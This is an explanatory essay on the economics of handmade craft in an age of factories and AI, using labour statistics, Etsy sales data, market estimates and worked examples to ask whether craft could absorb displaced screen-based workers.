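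Most buyers have become much richer since factories took over, but factories still make nearly all their furniture and cloth. Suppose a cabinetmaker takes 100 hours to make a table. A customer on the same hourly wage needs at least 100 hours' pay to buy it, whether in 1900 or 2026. Economic growth helps only by making other things cheaper, which leaves the customer more money to spend on the table.

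Economic growth has greatly reduced the share of household budgets spent on food. British working-class families spent more than half their budgets on food in the early 1900s, while households now spend little more than a tenth on food to eat at home. Some of the money this freed went to restaurants, care and education, which supports Imas's wider claim about work that involves people. Very little seems to have gone to handmade objects. Much of the money went to larger homes and to things that hardly anyone had in 1900, such as cars, foreign holidays and electronics, as Trammell's argument about new products would predict.

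Even the watch market supports Trammell's argument in one respect. The Apple Watch, introduced in 2015, is also a health monitor and a small computer. Works in Progress reports that Apple and Rolex now compete to be the largest watch company by revenue. Buyers still bought an old luxury, but they spent about as much on a new machine-made product as on the leading luxury brand.

The evidence so far favors Trammell's explanation for handmade objects in general, and Imas's for the few that became luxuries. The future could be different, because factories made food and clothes cheap but not housing or medical care, which now take up much of what households save on food and clothes. If AI made housing and medical care cheap too, a customer on an ordinary wage might have 100 hours' pay to spare for a table.

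## How many people craft work supports today

Few people make a living from craft, even in a rich country like the United States. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Craft and Fine Artists*, the country had 11,500 craft artists in 2025, or about one for every 150 software developers. The Bureau expects that number to grow about 2 per cent by 2035, to 11,800, compared with 3 per cent for all occupations.

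The Bureau's forecast for craft artists depends more on competition from factories than on AI. It says interest in local and handcrafted goods may create some work, but cheap machine-made items designed to look handmade may limit growth. It expects AI to reduce demand for illustrators, who belong to a group of fine artists projected to shrink by 3 per cent. It therefore considers craft slightly safer than illustration, but doesn't expect a revival.

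### Employees, studio owners and part-timers

The median craft artist earned $46,080 in 2025, about 10 per cent less than the median American worker. But the survey behind that figure covers only employees, and 58 per cent of craft and fine artists are self-employed, so the median is a poor guide to what a potter with her own studio earns. The survey counted 11,220 fine artists, according to Adobe, compared with 28,900 in the Bureau's full count.

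Other figures suggest that a typical craft artist may earn much less. Arizona State University's *Craft Artists*, a careers page, lists 35,199 craft artists, three times the Bureau's count, with median earnings of $17,389. A quarter of them earn less than $9,425, and a tenth earn more than $58,351. These figures probably include many people who sell craft part-time. The Bureau notes that many artists have a second job because it can be hard to live on sales of their work.

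The university also projects growth of 23.3 per cent by 2035, about ten times the Bureau's rate. Including part-time makers could explain the university's larger total, but it less obviously explains the faster growth. The Bureau's forecast deserves more weight because the Bureau publishes its methods. Even the university's forecast would add only about 8,200 makers nationwide in a decade.

Counting more trades gives a larger total but also includes factory workers. The United States has roughly 100,000 cabinetmakers and bench carpenters, many of whom use machines to build standard kitchen units. Jewellers, whose median pay is $52,540, include people who do repairs and appraisals as well as people who make rings by hand. Britain has no comparable count because its occupation codes group studio makers with factory workers.

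### Room for a tenth of developers and designers

If AI displaced a tenth of American software developers and designers, craft would have to grow enormously to employ them. There are about 1.72 million developers, 197,830 graphic designers and 113,330 designers of websites and apps. A tenth of the total is about 203,000 people, so the number of craft artists would have to rise to almost 19 times its current level:

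(11,500 + 203,000) / 11,500 ≈ 18.7

Based on the university's higher count, craft employment would have to grow to nearly seven times its current level. Adding all cabinetmakers to the Bureau's count lowers the multiple to just under three, but this counts factory jobs as craft. The true multiple would be slightly higher in each case because the figures for designers leave out the self-employed.

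Paying 203,000 new makers the median craft wage would cost about $9.4 billion a year. Customers would have to spend more than that, since makers also have to pay for materials, tools and workspace. Sales on Etsy, the largest online marketplace associated with handmade goods, totaled $10.5 billion worldwide in 2025, and many of the items sold were not handmade.

Americans could afford it, though. The $9.4 billion comes to about $70 for each of the country's roughly 130 million households, or perhaps $140 once the makers' costs are included. But most households would have to want more handmade things every year and buy them from American makers.

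Few displaced workers would welcome a move into craft work. A graphic designer on median pay would lose 27 per cent of her income by moving to the median craft wage, and a developer would lose 66 per cent. Both would also need to learn the trade. Craft is a plausible second career for some, but it could not absorb the workers displaced by a large fall in screen-based work.

### What Etsy's sales show

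Etsy's results are the best available record of demand over time, but they are a flawed measure of craft. The figures below cover its main marketplace, except for the 2019 and 2020 seller and buyer counts, which cover the whole company, including Reverb, a musical instrument site it owned at the time.

| Year | Sales | Active sellers | Active buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $4.7 billion | 2.7 million | 46.4 million |
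| 2020 | $9.5 billion | 4.4 million | 81.9 million |
| 2021 | $12.2 billion | | |
| 2022 | $11.8 billion | 5.4 million | 89.4 million |
| 2025 | $10.5 billion | 5.6 million | 86.5 million |

Most of these numbers come from the company's annual results announcements, Etsy (2021), Etsy (2023) and Etsy (2026), whose financial summaries are marked unaudited. The 2019 sales figure excludes $242.4 million for Reverb, the amount given in eSeller365's *Etsy Q4 & FY19 Earnings Rock*. Sales for 2020 and 2021 are calculated from growth rates in an earnings call transcribed by Statementdog, an investment website.

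Sales on Etsy more than doubled between 2019 and 2025. American consumer prices rose by about 26 per cent over the same period, so sales grew by about 75 per cent after inflation. All of that growth came in the first two years, when the pandemic closed shops and craft fairs. Since 2021, sales have fallen by 14 per cent, or about 28 per cent after inflation. These adjustments are approximate because many buyers and sellers live outside the United States.

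Face masks account for little of the surge in Etsy's sales, since they made up only 4 per cent of sales in the last quarter of 2020. Some of the increase was probably spending that moved online from craft fairs and local shops. A potter who lost her stall in 2020 and opened an Etsy shop would have added to Etsy's sales even if she sold no more pots than before.

The growth also came entirely from more buyers. The average buyer spent about $104 in 2019, $132 in 2022 and $121 in 2025. After inflation, the 2025 figure is about 8 per cent lower than in 2019. The newer customers may be more casual shoppers who pull the average down. Only 5.9 million of the 86.5 million buyers, or 7 per cent, counted as habitual, meaning they bought on at least six days in a year and spent more than $200.

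#### Sellers share the sales thinly

Sales averaged about $1,870 per seller in 2025, before the cost of materials. That is 4 per cent of the median craft wage and, after inflation, at least 15 per cent less than in 2019, because the number of sellers grew faster than real sales. The average combines a few large shops with many tiny ones, so most sellers presumably take in less.

Etsy also keeps a larger share of what customers spend. Its revenue, which includes listing and transaction fees and the advertising sellers buy, rose from 16 per cent of the company's sales in 2019 to 24 per cent in 2025. Sellers can therefore be worse off even when customers spend the same amount.

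Etsy's number of active sellers is not a count of jobs, because some active sellers sell nothing and the total depends on what Etsy charges them. In the third quarter of 2025, Etsy had 10.9 per cent fewer active sellers than a year earlier, which it linked to a set-up fee introduced in April 2024. The share of sellers who made a sale rose, so the fee seems mainly to have removed shops that were hardly trading.

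#### Factory goods on a craft site

The sales figures include many items that aren't handmade. Etsy has allowed mass-manufactured items since 2013, according to Google's company profile, and it also sells vintage goods and craft supplies. In 2022 it announced stricter enforcement of its rules on handmade goods. *Etsy's new CEO cracks down on AI listings* (Wahba, 2026) describes resold products, goods from overseas factories and AI-generated art spreading across the site. Sellers complained that AI-supported listings often ranked above theirs in search results and undercut their prices.

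Etsy doesn't publish separate sales figures for handmade goods. If handmade goods' share of total sales has fallen since 2019, handmade sales grew by less than 75 per cent after inflation and may not have grown at all. For example, if their share had fallen from 70 per cent to 40 per cent, handmade sales would have stayed flat after inflation.

### Whether AI has sent buyers towards handmade goods

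No data since 2022 show spending moving towards handmade goods because of AI. Etsy's sales fell by 11 per cent between 2022 and 2025, or nearly a fifth after inflation, while AI tools were spreading quickly. This is only weak evidence against such a shift, because shoppers were also returning to physical shops after the pandemic, and some people who wanted handmade things may have left Etsy because it had filled up with AI products.

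Etsy's sales have recovered in 2026. Third-quarter sales were $2.65 billion, 9 per cent higher than a year earlier, and Wahba reports that the number of active buyers rose for the first time in two years. In February, Etsy had expected only slight growth for the year. Its chief executive, Kruti Patel Goyal, told investors that human creativity and craftsmanship would matter more as AI made products easier to copy.

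She may be right, but she also has an interest in investors believing it. The results count pottery and printed T-shirts together, and Etsy had been working on its search results, app and advertising. In October it began requiring more disclosure of AI use and, for most listings, at least one unedited photo of the product against a real background. Those rules cannot explain the third-quarter rise because Etsy announced them after the quarter had ended.

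If sales grew by 9 per cent a year above inflation, they would still take almost four years to return to their 2021 level in real terms.

Household spending surveys can't settle the question either, because they don't record how goods were made, so a hand-thrown bowl and a moulded one both count as crockery. Asking buyers directly is also unreliable, since they may believe that a factory bowl with a rustic glaze is handmade. Sales at craft fairs whose organisers check who made the work would be a better source. If these rose faster than sales of similar factory goods, and rose most in categories where AI products had become common, AI would be a plausible cause.

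### The trillion-dollar handicrafts market

Press articles sometimes put the global handicrafts market at around a trillion dollars. These figures usually come from market-research firms, which sell their full reports and seldom publish enough of their methods to check the totals. Definitions of a handicraft also vary, and may include factory-made home decorations or machine-woven rugs in a traditional pattern. Two firms' estimates for the same year can differ by hundreds of billions of dollars.

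A trillion dollars a year spent on handicrafts would be about $122 for every person on earth, roughly what the average Etsy buyer spends on the site in a year ($121). That is hard to believe if handicraft means something made largely by hand. The total is more plausible if it includes a great deal of factory production, but then it can't be used to estimate how many makers the market supports.

Forecasts of growth in this market are no more reliable. A firm that widens its definition of the market between editions of its report can show growth even if sales have not risen.

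### High prices and low earnings

Makers can earn little from handmade goods that seem expensive to buyers. A potter who sells bowls for $35 each on Etsy would keep about $26.50 per bowl after the site's average charges, or $21.50 if clay, glaze and firing cost $5. To earn the median craft wage of $46,080, she would have to sell about 2,140 bowls a year, or 41 a week, which is 40 times the sales of the average Etsy seller.

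A potter can't spend the whole week making bowls. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, most craft and fine artists spend their time and effort selling their work and building a reputation. AI could help her write product descriptions and advertising, which would leave more time for making bowls. But other potters could use it too, and if they all made more bowls for the same number of customers, prices would probably fall.

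Low earnings make it hard to train successors. The charity Heritage Crafts now has well over 100 entries on its Red List of crafts at risk of dying out in Britain. A craft can be on the list even if people still want its products. A basketmaker with a waiting list, for example, may be unable to afford an apprentice. If she earns £25,000 a year and spends a quarter of her time teaching for two years, she gives up £12,500 of income before paying the apprentice anything. The apprentice may then leave to set up a rival workshop.

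If buyers wanted a basket maker's work badly enough, she could raise her prices to cover the cost of training. Where makers cannot do this, trainees are scarce partly because too few customers will pay the full cost of keeping the craft going. Apprenticeship grants can help a craft survive while its last few makers retire, but they cannot support large numbers of jobs unless sales also grow.

### Makers in poorer countries

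A craft can also disappear from a rich country because people elsewhere do it for less. Nobody in Britain now makes cricket balls by hand commercially, according to the Red List, but there is still demand for handmade balls, which workers in India and Pakistan stitch.

The difference in labour costs is greatest for things that take a long time to make. At the median American craft wage, about $22 an hour, a rug that takes 300 hours costs $6,600 in labour. At $2 an hour it costs $600, and shipping adds little by comparison. An American who becomes richer and decides to buy a handmade rug will therefore probably buy one from India or Nepal. American makers are better protected when the work has to be done nearby, as with fitting a suit or a staircase, or when the customer wants a particular person's work.

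If Imas is right that richer buyers will spend more on things made by people, weavers in poorer countries could be among those who benefit most. But they would depend on customers they never meet, and on the exporters and shops that take much of the final price. The weavers are also exposed to trade policy. India's carpet makers sell most of their output abroad, and the United States is their largest market. In August 2025 the American tariff on most Indian goods rose to 50 per cent, so Indian weavers might have lost orders that autumn even if no machine could copy their rugs.
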